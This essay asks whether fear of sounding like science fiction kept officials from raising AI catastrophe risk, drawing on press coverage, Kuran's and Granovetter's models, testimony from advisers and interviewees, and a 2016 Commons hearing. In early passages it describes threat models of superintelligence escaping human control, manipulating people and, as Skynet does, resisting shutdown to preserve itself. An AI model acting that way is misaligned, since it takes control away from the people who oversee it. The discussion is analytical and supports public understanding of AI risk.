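# Did fear of sounding like science fiction keep officials from raising AI catastrophe?

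## What is the claim, and how would the fear keep officials quiet?

An AI catastrophe is mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers had warned of one for decades, yet before 2023 few governments treated it as a matter for policy. One explanation for the delay is that the danger sounded like the plot of the film *The Terminator*, and that officials expected people to laugh at anyone who raised it. Although this is easy to believe, it is hard to test, because outsiders can't distinguish an official who keeps quiet out of embarrassment from one who has nothing to say.

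### What the warnings were about

The warnings concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a page by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the subject, argues that such a machine could be dangerous without being conscious or wicked. It could have a goal in the narrow sense that a heat-seeking missile has one. It would be very good at reaching its goals, and if they differed from people's, people might simply be in the way, like an anthill at the site of a hydroelectric dam whose builders have nothing against ants. The machine wouldn't need a body, since with an internet connection it could outsmart financial markets, or pay and manipulate humans to do its work. Humans control tigers by being smarter than them, and if humans give up their place as the smartest species, they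 may give up control too. This is usually called "loss of control", meaning that AI systems act against people's wishes in ways that people can no longer correct, with extinction as the worst outcome.

In May 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, including Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, made the case in the newspaper *The Independent*. They repeated Irving Good's 1965 point that machines with superhuman intelligence could keep improving their own design. They wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, while its long-term impact depends on "whether it can be controlled at all".

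*The Terminator*, released in 1984, tells nearly this story. People hand control of their defences to a computer network called Skynet, which becomes intelligent, decides that all humans are a threat and tries to exterminate them. In the sequel, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and Skynet fights back. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes dialogue from both films to show that Skynet acts to preserve itself and not out of hatred, in reply to the common complaint that the comparison is wrong because real AI would not hate us. Many researchers fear something close to Skynet's behaviour. On this reading, the film and the warnings share two premises: people may create AI more powerful than themselves, and the AI may not share their goals. The film also adds a time-travelling cyborg assassin and gives the humans a roughly fair fight, which a superintelligence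 probably would not.

The film also became the shorthand partly because there were few alternatives. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, points to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging a thing by the examples that come most easily to mind. There are few historical examples of the world nearly ending, and fewer in which a new technology was to blame, so both experts and the public draw on vivid fiction.

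People who worked on AI risk found its resemblance to The Terminator a nuisance. skluug, a forum writer, suspects that most of those who insisted the risk was "not like Terminator" were reasoning backwards, denying the resemblance because audiences think the film is silly and they did not want the risk to look silly too. This is a guess about other people's motives. If it is right, the fear of sounding ridiculous shaped what even people who worked on the risk were willing to say.

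### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

In an article pegged to the Johnny Depp thriller *Transcendence*, Hawking cautioned that it was "tempting to dismiss the notion of highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction". Some editors did dismiss it that way. TechRadar headlined its story *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*, with the line "Now that's scary" underneath. Popular Science responded to Hawking in a series on robotics myths with *Robots Are Evil*, subtitled "The Sci-Fi Myth of Killer Machines".

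In June 2014, Elon Musk told CNBC that he had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on them. "There have been movies about this, you know, like Terminator," he said, adding that people should try to make sure the outcomes were good (quoted in Fortune, 2017). One of the interviewers asked whether he wanted the technology "used for good and not Terminator-like evil", according to the transcript in Pacific Standard's *Should We Be Worried About Artificial Intelligence, Um, Turning on Us?* Within a day, Weiss's *Elon Musk* (2014) carried the headline "I'm Afraid of a 'Terminator'-Like Catastrophe", which does not appear among Musk's quoted remarks, and referred to his "paranoia". Consumerist's *Elon Musk Cites ‘Terminator’ As A Reason To “Keep An Eye On” Artificial Intelligence* (2014) opened with "Ruh roh" and went on to mention robot overlords and chains of slavery.

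Musk warned of the danger again in August, when he recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (The Christian Science Monitor, *Will the machines take over*). He spoke of it again that autumn, and Geier's (2014) report, *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, opened by listing HAL 9000, Skynet and the machines from *The Matrix*. In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reported this soberly and included a sceptic's reply, but one of its subheadings was "Rise of the robots".

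In the new year, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on building safety into AI systems. The letter was mild, and Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* criticized CNET and the BBC for their alarming headlines about it. Then someone on Reddit asked Bill Gates how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, meaning a threat of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," Gates replied, according to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary*. He expected the trouble to come a few decades after machines had taken over many jobs, and could not see why some people were unconcerned. TechRadar's *Scared of robots* added "Asimo's going to get you", referring to Honda's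 small walking robot. Silicon UK ran its story, *Bill Gates*, beside a cartoonish robot chase captioned "Crush, kill, destroy".

An official who followed all this would have learned that the press tended to illustrate warnings about superintelligence with robots. The Future of Life Institute complains that articles about Hawking's warning typically carried a picture of "an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon", and that AI researchers rolled their eyes at them. But the mockery was light and mostly confined to headlines and captions, while the articles themselves often reported the warning fairly. The targets were two very rich men and a world-famous scientist, and none of them seems to have lost anything by it. A junior minister might not have been able to shrug it off as easily.

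Terminator imagery also doesn't dominate AI coverage in general. Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, in *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, coded 818 images from articles about AI in six German quality newspapers and magazines. Humans made up 44% of the pictured objects in 2019 and 45% in 2022–23, while robots fell from 16% to 7%. They do cite an automated study of news images from 2015 to 2019 in which robots were the most common type, so the result depends on which coverage is studied. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* acknowledges that stills from the films accompany some articles, but finds much reporting on AI too credulous rather than too alarmed. An official could talk about AI and jobs with little risk of press coverage that invoked Skynet, but neither work isolates stories about extinction, which is where the robots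 of 2014 and 2015 appeared.

### Three versions of the claim

The claim that fear of Terminator comparisons kept officials quiet could mean three things. Officials may have been worried and hidden it, which can be called silenced worry. They may never have formed a view because the subject seemed too unserious to read about, which is better called neglect. Or they may have heard the warnings, found them unconvincing, and said "science fiction" to end the conversation politely, which is disbelief.

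Only silenced worry and neglect count as deterrence, because only in those cases would officials have acted differently if nobody had ridiculed the idea. The worried official would have spoken, and the neglectful one would at least have looked into the risk. The disbeliever would still have said nothing, as officials do about most things they think are untrue.

Doubting that AI was dangerous was a respectable position in those years. A few days before Gates's Reddit session, Eric Horvitz, a senior figure at Microsoft Research, had said that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risks, according to The Week's *Bill Gates*. Rollo Carpenter, the chatbot maker whom the BBC quoted as a counterpoint to Hawking, thought people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, became known for comparing the worry to fear of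 overpopulation on Mars. The Future of Life Institute calls the remark misleading and says Ng does care about safety but expects superhuman AI later than others do. Still, an official who consulted a few experts in 2015 could have been sincerely reassured.

The versions overlap. A minister may sincerely disbelieve in superintelligence only because civil servants have never sent up a paper on it. In that case, fear of ridicule kept the civil servants quiet and shaped the minister's view without the minister noticing.

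### From ridicule to silence

A person who expects to be laughed at for raising a subject expects to lose standing, career prospects or votes. That harm falls on the speaker immediately, while everyone shares the benefit of a slightly lower chance of disaster, including colleagues who stayed quiet. The benefit would also come too late for most politicians to be proved right during their careers. In the mid-2010s, most people on record as worried about superhuman AI thought it was at least decades away, according to the Future of Life Institute. When AI researchers at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico estimated when human-level AI would arrive, their median answer was 2045.

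The economist Timur Kuran built a theory of revolution on the same imbalance in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). He wanted to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised nearly everyone, including, in the Iranian case, the CIA and Khomeini himself. He argued that people who dislike their government hide their dislike for as long as the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification, which he later defined as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference" (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*).

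In the model a person has a private preference $x$ somewhere between 0, the government's position, and 1, the opposition's, and must side with one or the other in public. Two things matter to the choice. One is reputation: each side rewards its supporters, and rewards them better the more of them there are. The other is integrity, since it hurts to say what one does not think. If $S$ is the share of people (weighted by influence) whom this person expects to back the opposition, he or she joins them when

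$$F(S) + N(x) > f(1-S) + N(1-x),$$

where $F$ and $f$ are the reputational rewards from the opposition and the government, and $N$ is the comfort of speaking close to one's real view. Suppose, to make it concrete, that every one of these rises one for one and that the two sides reward equal support equally. The condition then shrinks to $S + x > 1$. A person with a private preference of 0.7 speaks up on expecting more than 30% support, and one at 0.4 waits for more than 60%. The value of the revolution itself appears nowhere in the formula. Kuran leaves it out because one ordinary person's voice hardly affects the result, so each person treats the outcome as a collective good or bad that will arrive regardless.

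For AI, 0 stands for "this is science fiction" and 1 for "this is a serious danger". Kuran's model fits well but not perfectly. A committee chair has a better chance of changing something by speaking than one citizen among millions, which should make speech more likely than Kuran's formula implies. Kuran also assumes that backing neither side, which earns no reputational reward, is never the best choice. But a legislator in 2015 could go a whole career without mentioning superintelligence and face no penalty. Any falsification would therefore mostly have been omission, which is easier on the conscience than lying and leaves less evidence.

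Politicians depend on aides to choose most of their briefings and draft most of their speeches. Aides' incentives are more lopsided than politicians', because an aide takes the blame if the papers mock an odd topic in a speech, but nobody notices if the topic is left out. Hillary Clinton's 2017 memoir mentions staff with this kind of worry. When an adviser suppresses a private concern, the politician never acquires it and neglects the issue. Even a small risk of embarrassment can keep a topic out, because each person in the chain screens topics for the next.

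In the last step, other people misread the silence. Psychologists call the result pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but each wrongly believes that most others reject it. A Princeton University page gives Miller and McFarland's (1991) definition, which says people believe their private thoughts and feelings to be "different from those of others, even though one's public behavior is identical". The page's example is the first weeks of university, when every new student acts at ease so as not to stand out and believes everyone else's ease is real. Similarly, legislators who were privately uneasy about AI would see calm colleagues, and each would conclude that the unease was a personal quirk.

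Preference falsification by individuals produces pluralistic ignorance, a mistake shared by the group, which in turn reinforces the falsification. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998), a study of student drinking, describes pressures that make behaviour more uniform and closer to the supposed norm over time. Kuran's *Now out of Never* makes the same point about Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their dislike of their governments misled everyone, themselves included, about how easily those governments could fall.

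### Ten legislators

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) showed that a single person can determine whether a group with much hidden agreement speaks up or stays silent. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will, the point at which the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 on the edge of a riot, but he meant the model to cover any yes-or-no choice in which acting is safer when others do it too.

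Ten legislators might all be privately uneasy about AI, each with a different threshold for the number of colleagues who must speak first. The thresholds run from 0, for the one who will speak whatever the others do, to 9, for the most cautious, who waits for everyone else. The legislator at 0 makes a speech, which is enough for the one at 1. Those two speeches bring in the one at 2, and so on until all ten have spoken.

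If the legislator who needed one colleague to speak first instead needs two, the first legislator still speaks, but one speech is no longer enough to prompt anyone else, so the other nine stay silent. This change raises the average threshold from 4.5 to 4.6.

Granovetter writes the process as $r(t+1) = F[r(t)]$, where $r(t)$ is the share of the group that has acted by time $t$ and $F(r)$ is the share whose thresholds are at or below $r$. The process stops where $F(r) = r$. In the original chamber, $F(0) = 0.1$, $F(0.1) = 0.2$ and so on up to 1, so the process continues until everyone has acted. In the altered chamber, $F(0.1)$ is still 0.1, so the process stops after a tenth of the group has acted.

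A reporter in the first gallery would describe a legislature gripped by fear of AI, while a reporter in the second would describe one crank and nine sensible people. Granovetter warns that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". A long silence about superintelligence therefore does not show that officials thought it nonsense. Nor does it show that they were secretly alarmed, because a chamber with one worrier and nine sincere sceptics would also have produced exactly one speech.

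Another reason not to rely too heavily on the example is that when Macy and Evtushenko (2020) reran the threshold model with a little randomness in what individuals do, cascades became less sensitive to small changes in the make-up of the group. For instance, if one of the legislators with a threshold of 2 happens to speak after only one colleague has, the gap closes and the rest follow. Legislators often act unpredictably in this way, so one unlucky gap could explain a quiet session, but it is a poor explanation for a decade of quiet in many countries at once. That would require most thresholds to be high, or most of the private worry to be missing.

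### What the claim predicts

If fear of ridicule did hold officials back, it should have left four kinds of trace.

If fear kept officials quiet, there should be a gap between what they thought privately and what they said in public. Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot, so the closest evidence is anonymous surveys, off-the-record interviews, diaries and memoirs. Only silenced worry produces such a gap, since an official who never looked into the subject has no private view to hide. Memoirs need care because once a worry has become respectable, people have good reason to remember having had it early.

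If fear kept officials quiet, their public wording should be milder than their drafts or the evidence they had seen. A committee that hears a witness describe human extinction and then publishes a paragraph on "long-term challenges" fits this pattern, but it could also have disbelieved the witness. A reason given at the time, such as a margin note or an email saying that the passage will make the report look silly, would distinguish fear from disbelief.

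If fear of ridicule kept officials quiet, people who did speak should have been visibly mocked. Some mockery appeared in the press in 2014 and 2015, but it was aimed at celebrities. For the claim to hold, politicians must have been mocked, or at least have expected to be. Their fear could have been real but mistaken. In that case, the record would show little mockery because hardly anyone was mocked, even though the fear strongly deterred officials from speaking.

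Finally, speech should rise suddenly once respected people have gone first. Suppose an eminent outsider speaks up, and the members of the stuck chamber count that speech as they would a colleague's. The outsider and the legislator at 0 make two speakers, which is enough for both of the legislators at 2. That makes four, and soon all ten have spoken, though none of them has learned anything new about AI. In Kuran's model people also carry unequal weight, a lieutenant in the capital more than a peasant in a remote region, so one prominent convert can have as much effect as several obscure ones. However, *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019), which put Kuran's theory into computer simulations, treats such cascades as possible but rare.

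A sudden rise is also the easiest of the four to misread. In Kuran's model, even people who never shared the new view adopt it once the reputational rewards have shifted far enough, so an official who spoke up late may not have been privately worried before. Officials who sincerely disbelieved might also have changed their minds when the technology improved. Timing should help separate these explanations, since a cascade ought to begin after respected people speak out, while officials persuaded by the technology ought to shift when new systems appear. But ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and leading scientists and company heads signed a public statement on extinction the following May, which leaves only six months to tell the two apart.

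## What have officials said about this fear themselves?

The best evidence of a fear of ridicule would be an official's own account of feeling it. Few officials have given one, perhaps because it means admitting both to an odd worry and to having kept quiet about it. The most useful testimony comes from a presidential candidate's memoir, two anonymous interviewees in an academic study, a handful of former advisers, and a company executive whose job was dealing with policymakers. Some describe their own behaviour, while others describe how someone else reacted. Several spoke only after ChatGPT had made the subject safer to raise, and most had something to gain from the way they told the story.

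### Clinton and the Iowa town hall

In *What Happened*, her memoir of losing the 2016 US presidential election, Hillary Clinton (2017) cites warnings from Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI could "one day pose an existential security threat". She quotes Musk calling AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization", and asks whether readers have ever seen a film in which machines start thinking for themselves "that ends well". She writes that each visit to Silicon Valley during the campaign left her more alarmed, and that her staff "lived in fear" that she would bring up "the rise of the robots" at a town hall in Iowa. "Maybe I should have," she adds, and tells policymakers to keep up with technology "instead of always playing catch-up".

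Iowa traditionally voted first in a party's nomination contest. Candidates spent months there taking voters' questions in small halls, with reporters listening, so sounding peculiar was risky.

Read alone, the paragraph is about extinction, or at least machines escaping human control, and it never mentions jobs. Other parts of the book do, according to Manning in *Hillary Clinton Says She Should Have Addressed 'Rise of the Robots'*. Clinton traces her concern to "a series of alarming conversations with leading technologists" and worries that self-driving cars could put millions of truckers and taxi drivers out of work. She also cites estimates that automation could leave a third of American men aged 25 to 54 without work by 2050. "The rise of the robots" could refer to either danger. The BBC had used nearly the same words as a subheading in its story on Hawking's extinction warning, but *Rise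 of the Robots* was also the title of a well-known 2015 book about unemployment. Her staff may have dreaded a speech about truck drivers losing their jobs, which would have been gloomy and off-message but not absurd.

Clinton had a chance to explain herself in November 2017, when the radio host Hugh Hewitt asked her about large technology companies. She said Gates, Musk and Hawking were "sounding an alarm that we're not hearing", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hillary Clinton US is totally unprepared for rise of AI*. But her examples, reported in Business Insider's *'Artificial intelligence is not our friend'*, were drivers losing their jobs to autonomous cars and personal data that "can be manipulated against us". She cited people who feared extinction but applied their warning mostly to jobs and privacy. She probably did not distinguish between these dangers, so the Iowa remark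 is weak evidence that she was hiding a worry about extinction in particular.

Clinton describes her own alarm first-hand, but her account of her staff's fear is second-hand and told as a joke. She doesn't name an adviser or mention anyone cutting a passage from a speech. She also wrote with hindsight, in a book meant to explain her defeat, and having listened to Musk and Hawking makes her look far-sighted. Manning calls a very similar remark by Musk recent at the time the book came out, which suggests that Clinton's paragraph mixes what she heard during the campaign with what she read afterwards. Still, she had no strong motive to invent the story, since few American voters in 2017 would have thought better of her for worrying about AI.

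If her account is accurate, she kept quiet about her worry because the people around her feared how it would sound. Their fear may have affected only what she said. She told Hewitt that she had planned to set up a blue-ribbon commission of people with varied expertise to work out American policy on AI. As president, she could have put officials to work on the subject even if she avoided it in town halls.

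### Sixteen interviews

The closest thing to systematic evidence is *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021), a study by two political scientists at the University of Warwick. They interviewed 16 people from late 2019 through 2020, all of whom had a role in governing AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants working for the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and the rest came from civil society groups and business. The study covered global catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of ruinous harm to all or much of humanity, which includes pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI.

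Each interview lasted 30 to 80 minutes. The interviewers worked from a list of open questions and asked follow-ups. They asked about the person's work, the dangers technology might bring over the next 50 to 100 years, how well existing arrangements dealt with those dangers, what stood in the way of doing better, and what part the public should play. They then used thematic analysis, labelling passages of the transcripts by the idea each expressed, grouping related labels, and looking for patterns across the groups. They developed the labels as they read and did not start with a hypothesis to test.

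Embarrassment was not a listed topic, but it came up in remarks about language that the researchers labelled "GCR brand", where GCR stands for global catastrophic risk. One interviewee said that such talk "scares" senior leaders and that policymakers who work on reducing risk would see it as "too far out". This person preferred a duller phrase. Another hoped that within three to five years it would be possible to tell a four-star general about working on such risks without being "looked at like I'm a doomsday prepper".

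The first remark is second-hand, since it describes how other people react, and it may not be about ridicule. A leader who is scared by the subject is not laughing at it, and may even believe it. "Too far out" is closer to the complaint about science fiction, but someone who had considered the danger and rejected it might use the same words. Theoretical writing on the subject had persuaded the speaker to talk to decision-makers about the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at about human level or above. This one person still gave the warning, but in different words because of the reaction they expected.

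The second speaker was describing first-hand what it is like to raise the subject. He or she had by then left a government research post for a non-governmental organization, so the remark is about pitching to officials from outside and doesn't show whether fear of such looks had kept the speaker quiet in government. The insult, "doomsday prepper", has nothing to do with robots, and someone who worked on engineered viruses could expect the same look from the general. This suggests that at least part of the ridicule attached to any talk of the end of the world, and that AI might have had an image problem even without *The Terminator*.

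Both speakers were anonymous, so they could not gain public credit for what they said. A campaigner whose pitch fails does have a private reason to blame stigma, because that is more comfortable than admitting the pitch was weak. But the interviewee who spoke of doomsday preppers also gave another reason why catastrophe gets so little attention. This person said lawmakers are like "single parents with three jobs", with no room to think about anything except the next thing.

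Nathan and Hyams conclude that global catastrophic risk is often "deprioritised almost by accident" because political attention and time are overstretched. When they sorted the obstacles their interviewees described by level, they listed no new ones for individuals. They placed short-term incentives, the sidelining of the topic and the lack of a shared policy language at the institutional level, and economic and strategic competition above it.

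Nathan and Hyams describe a problem-solving mindset in which officials turn from a possible danger to whatever they can fix by extending what they already do. This leaves them very little to fix when no existing programme addresses the danger. Much of the testimony fits this description. An international civil servant said that people in that job respond to instructions from member states, the 24-hour news cycle and rival agencies competing for the same budget. A leading AI policymaker found it "quite difficult to have a conversation that's very meaningful" in very general terms. Someone in UK research policy, asked about future technological threats early in the Covid-19 pandemic, moved quickly to lessons from handling Covid.

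This kind of neglect would not count as deterrence, because an official with 40 other papers to read would have skipped the one on superintelligence even if nobody had mocked the idea. In practice, overload and embarrassment are hard to separate, since someone with too much to read probably drops the silliest-sounding paper first. Nathan and Hyams allow for this overlap. They call the "brand" problem a key issue and suggest that officials will respond better to ordinary terms such as "risk assessment", although alarming language may still help rouse the public.

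One interviewee's story reverses Clinton's account of a worried politician and nervous staff. The interviewee, who worked to influence legislators, persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress that some catastrophic risks deserved more attention. The member "doesn't really actually care or understand these issues", the interviewee said. The interviewee and the aide changed a small piece of wording in a directive, which steered a significant amount of money to relevant ethics research. Few people would ever read the directive, so there was little risk of ridicule.

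Several interviewees also said that speeches and articles by eminent figures were very influential. Nathan and Hyams give the example of Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, who wrote about AI in *The Atlantic* in 2018. Kuran's model predicts this influence, but busy people also read Kissinger simply because he was famous.

The sample cannot show how common any of these reactions were. Nathan and Hyams began with contacts they trusted and asked them for further names. This gave them access to very senior people, but the sample was far from random. Officials who thought the subject was nonsense were less likely to be in that network, or to spend an hour discussing it. People who cared about catastrophe and had noticed colleagues wincing were probably over-represented. Nathan and Hyams do not claim that their results hold for policymaking in general. The study does establish that,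 before ChatGPT, at least two people who dealt with senior officials expected the subject to put those officials off, though neither was talking about AI alone.

### Advisers who did speak

In June 2021 Dominic Cummings, formerly chief aide to the British prime minister Boris Johnson, told paying subscribers to his website that the first country to acquire AGI might be able to "subdue" all the others "and destroy us all". The Journal's *Dominic Cummings steps up criticism of Boris Johnson's suitability for office* reports his complaint that the government was not making AGI "a massive focus", although he had pushed for this while he worked in Downing Street. This is first-hand testimony that a senior government adviser raised the subject before 2023, without success.

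Cummings blamed the neglect of AGI on Johnson, not on embarrassment. He said Johnson believed that "focus is a menace to his freedom to do whatever he fancies today". This explanation is unsurprising, since Cummings was in open conflict with his former boss and made the same complaint about the government as a whole. But he had no obvious reason to protect any colleagues who had sneered at the idea, and describing them as small-minded would have suited his attack on Whitehall. Nathan and Hyams also found that the problem was inattention.

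James W. Phillips, a former special adviser to the prime minister on science and technology, came closer to describing ridicule. *'We need to be terrified for our lives'* (Phillips and Yudkowsky, 2023) is an edited conversation between him and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like present methods. "Concerns over AI are often dismissed as eccentric," Phillips said. He did not say who dismissed them, or that the prospect of being dismissed had ever kept him quiet. He spoke in July 2023, some weeks after leading scientists had signed the statement on extinction. He had also been lead author of a report on AI for Tony Blair and William Hague that called for public investment in the field, so he had reason to present the government as slow to understand.

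Phillips's explanation was mostly that policymakers don't understand AI. He said that a nuclear reactor has blueprints, whereas policymakers find it hard to grasp that AI systems can behave in ways nobody predicted. He added that senior government science advisers "don't seem to get what the end goal" of companies like OpenAI is, namely a machine that can do whatever a human can. Yudkowsky replied that before ChatGPT, developers could talk openly about building something smarter than humans because people did not take it seriously. If the science advisers had not understood the goal, they were not hiding private alarm about it. They might have failed to look into it because it sounded eccentric, but Phillips did not say so.

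At least one former official publicly argued that fears of AI catastrophe rested on bad reasoning. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, had been deputy chief technology officer at the White House. In January 2018 he began a series of articles criticizing the case for a "singularity", in which runaway progress takes computers beyond human control or understanding, according to Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018). Someone who only feared looking foolish could have avoided the topic, so Felten is the clearest example here of disbelief.

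More recent former officials talk about extreme risks without apparent discomfort. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Inside the Biden admin's AI Policy approach* reports that in a 2025 podcast interview he sorted AI's risks and opportunities into four categories: security, economics, society and existential. The interview doesn't show that he could say "existential" only after leaving office, because the word was far less risky by 2025 than it had been a decade earlier, and former officials speak more freely about most things.

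After leaving the Trump White House, where he worked in 2025, Dean Ball told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that some form of superintelligence was very likely within 20 years, and he called the use of AI for bioweapons research "a real threat model, obviously". He also argued that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to impulses that come from the people. An official with that philosophy might fully believe in a distant danger and talk about it without embarrassment, yet do little about it.

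### Rotten vegetables

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave the bluntest description of the stigma. He had never been in government, but he had spent years talking to policymakers on behalf of AI developers. In an August 2022 Twitter thread, Clark (2022) wrote that it was "functionally impossible" to publicly discuss the "weird (and legitimate)" problems of AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people want. He wrote that raising alignment was like "signing up to be pelted with rotten vegetables, or called a bigot". He also wrote that people at most AI policy meetings frowned on even the idea of building things that were "general" and "intelligent".

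Campaigners have described many private conversations with lawmakers since 2023, but Clark's account is valuable because he wrote it almost four months before ChatGPT appeared, when he could not have known that the subject would soon become respectable. He was describing his own reluctance and meetings he had attended. There are also reasons for caution. He had promised his followers one "spicy take" for every like, a format that rewards exaggeration, and his company presented itself as unusually careful about safety.

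Being called a bigot is also a different penalty from being laughed at. Clark did not explain the word, but elsewhere in the thread he wrote that people who worked on long-term AI policy tended to ignore or minimize the harms AI was already causing, which alienated others in the field. Some of the hostility he expected was therefore probably moral disapproval of people who seemed to prefer hypothetical victims to real ones, and a speaker could lose standing that way even if no one associated the warning with science fiction.

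Clark's thread offers several other reasons for official silence, most of them unrelated to stigma. Many people in policy meetings did not believe that a machine learning system could ever be truly smart, and further progress did not change their minds. Bias in AI systems got plenty of attention because officials could measure and audit it, while many long-term problems went undiscussed "because no one has a clue what to do about them". People who made arguments about safety often failed to acknowledge that countries were competing over AI, so policymakers stopped listening. Clark also said that a surprisingly large part of policy work at big technology companies consisted of steering governments' attention away from some area of progress. Some people in the field even thought it safer for governments to know almost nothing about how fast the most advanced AI was improving, which would have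 kept officials silent out of ignorance. Clark rejected that view.

Clark later hinted that he had been holding back. In March 2025 he said that he and Anthropic would be "more forthright about our views on AI" that year, especially about how quickly powerful systems were arriving. Willison quotes the promise in *5 Questions for Jack Clark* and says that he tends to ignore such talk from AI companies because they are raising money and trying to influence US policy. Holding back would resemble the falsification by omission that officials are supposed to have practised, but Clark gave no reason in that remark, and a company has commercial and political grounds for caution that a civil servant does not share.

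By June 2025 he had begun to sympathize with the officials. In an essay that the forum user Noosphere89 (2025) reposted in *Difficulties of Eschatological policy making*, he wrote that people who believe AI could end the world often fail to see "how completely crazy they sound". He imagined a senior policymaker's morning, with a land war in Europe, world trade in turmoil, the United States and China seemingly headed for a collision, and a classified briefing on 17 groups planning attacks on the public. Then an earnest young person with a PhD announces that "something akin to god is coming in two years" and that everyone will die unless the policymaker deals with it immediately.

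In this scene the visitor, rather than the policymaker, risks looking ridiculous. The policymaker has a crowded day and gets no reward for acting. If the measures succeed, they avert or delay a catastrophe that most people never knew about and that only a minority of the rest expected. The policymaker becomes known as someone who "did something", though it is hard to tell whether it was the right thing. The experts who asked for the measures say they bought a little time, and ask for more.

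## How did official reports before 2023 treat superintelligence?

Several official reports on AI published between 2016 and 2021 mentioned superintelligence, usually for a few sentences before moving on to jobs, data and driverless cars. Parliamentary committees also publish the evidence they receive, so readers can compare what members heard with what the committees printed, and examine the reasons they gave for setting the subject aside.

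Some official reports set superintelligence aside because nobody had made progress towards it, which is a reason based on evidence. Others said that it was decades away, or that talk of it misled or frightened the public. This last complaint comes closest to fear of ridicule, but someone who thinks a danger imaginary will also complain that films exaggerate it. "Decades away" may be a sincere forecast or a polite way of dropping an awkward subject, and the wording would be the same in either case. The wording is therefore weaker evidence of officials' motives than of what they had heard and which reasons they thought respectable enough to print.

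### The Terminator question

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, opened an inquiry into robotics and AI in March 2016. According to its report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the committee chose the subject after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. If the government couldn't summarize its evidence on AI in general, it probably had no considered view of superintelligence, which looks like neglect.

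The MPs received 67 written submissions. One of them, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, came from the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price, who had co-founded the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He explained what superintelligence would be, argued that each step towards it would be worth a great deal of money, and said that nobody knew whether the result would be good or bad. He quoted Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control", and Irving Good, who urged in 1965 that the matter was "worthy of emphasis outside science fiction". Price asked the committee not to put the issue off for another decade because it seemed "too hard or too much like science fiction", or because other AI issues seemed more pressing. He evidently expected some people in government to react that way.

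The committee held its first hearing on 24 May. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), the chair, Nicola Blackwood, began by trying to describe the range of opinion tactfully. "I don't quite know how to say it," she said, before settling on "divergent views". She quoted Elon Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". Nick Jennings, speaking for a Royal Society working group, replied that general AI "much like you see in the movies" was "an extremely long way away".

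Jim Dowd, a Labour MP, later put the question more soberly, asking whether the public feared that people were creating "an entity" they "may not be able to control". Philip Nelson, the chair of Research Councils UK, called such fears understandable and talked about regulation and the accident rates of driverless cars in California.

Dowd's colleague Graham Stringer then said, "In a way, I apologise for this question, but I cannot resist," and asked "the 'Terminator' question". He asked whether there was any danger, "even in the middle distance", of AI getting out of control as Skynet does. Rob Buckingham, who ran the UK Atomic Energy Authority's robotics centre, warned that going "too much down the sci-fi route" would distract from jobs and growth, and said that the world was "an awfully long way away" from *The Terminator*. Jennings thought that nobody in the room would be troubled by it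 in their lifetime. Stringer said that it might happen in the more distant future. When Nelson answered that the future was hard to predict, Stringer replied, "But you're not ruling it out." Nelson said that if people used and regulated the technology well, "those scenarios are headed off right away".

Stringer's apology is rare direct evidence that an elected politician found the question embarrassing. It can't have embarrassed him much, since he asked it on the record and followed up twice. Naming the film himself may have helped by making his colleagues less likely to laugh at him.

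Other MPs teased Graham Stringer anyway. Matt Warman, a Conservative, moved on to unemployment by "setting aside the Skynet problem". Dowd referred to "Graham's apocalyptic vision" and called the *Star Trek* films "infinitely better", though he then asked whether engineers could build in something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Blackwood ended the session by drawing everyone back "from the apocalyptic abyss", and told the next witnesses that some of the questions had been "earthbound and some not". The teasing was friendly and nobody stopped Stringer from speaking, but it might have led a more cautious MP to ask about something else.

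Experts from respected institutions told the MPs that the danger was very remote, and none of the four on the panel disagreed. The teasing does not explain the scientists' answers. An MP who believed them had a reason to drop the subject even without any fear of sounding like science fiction.

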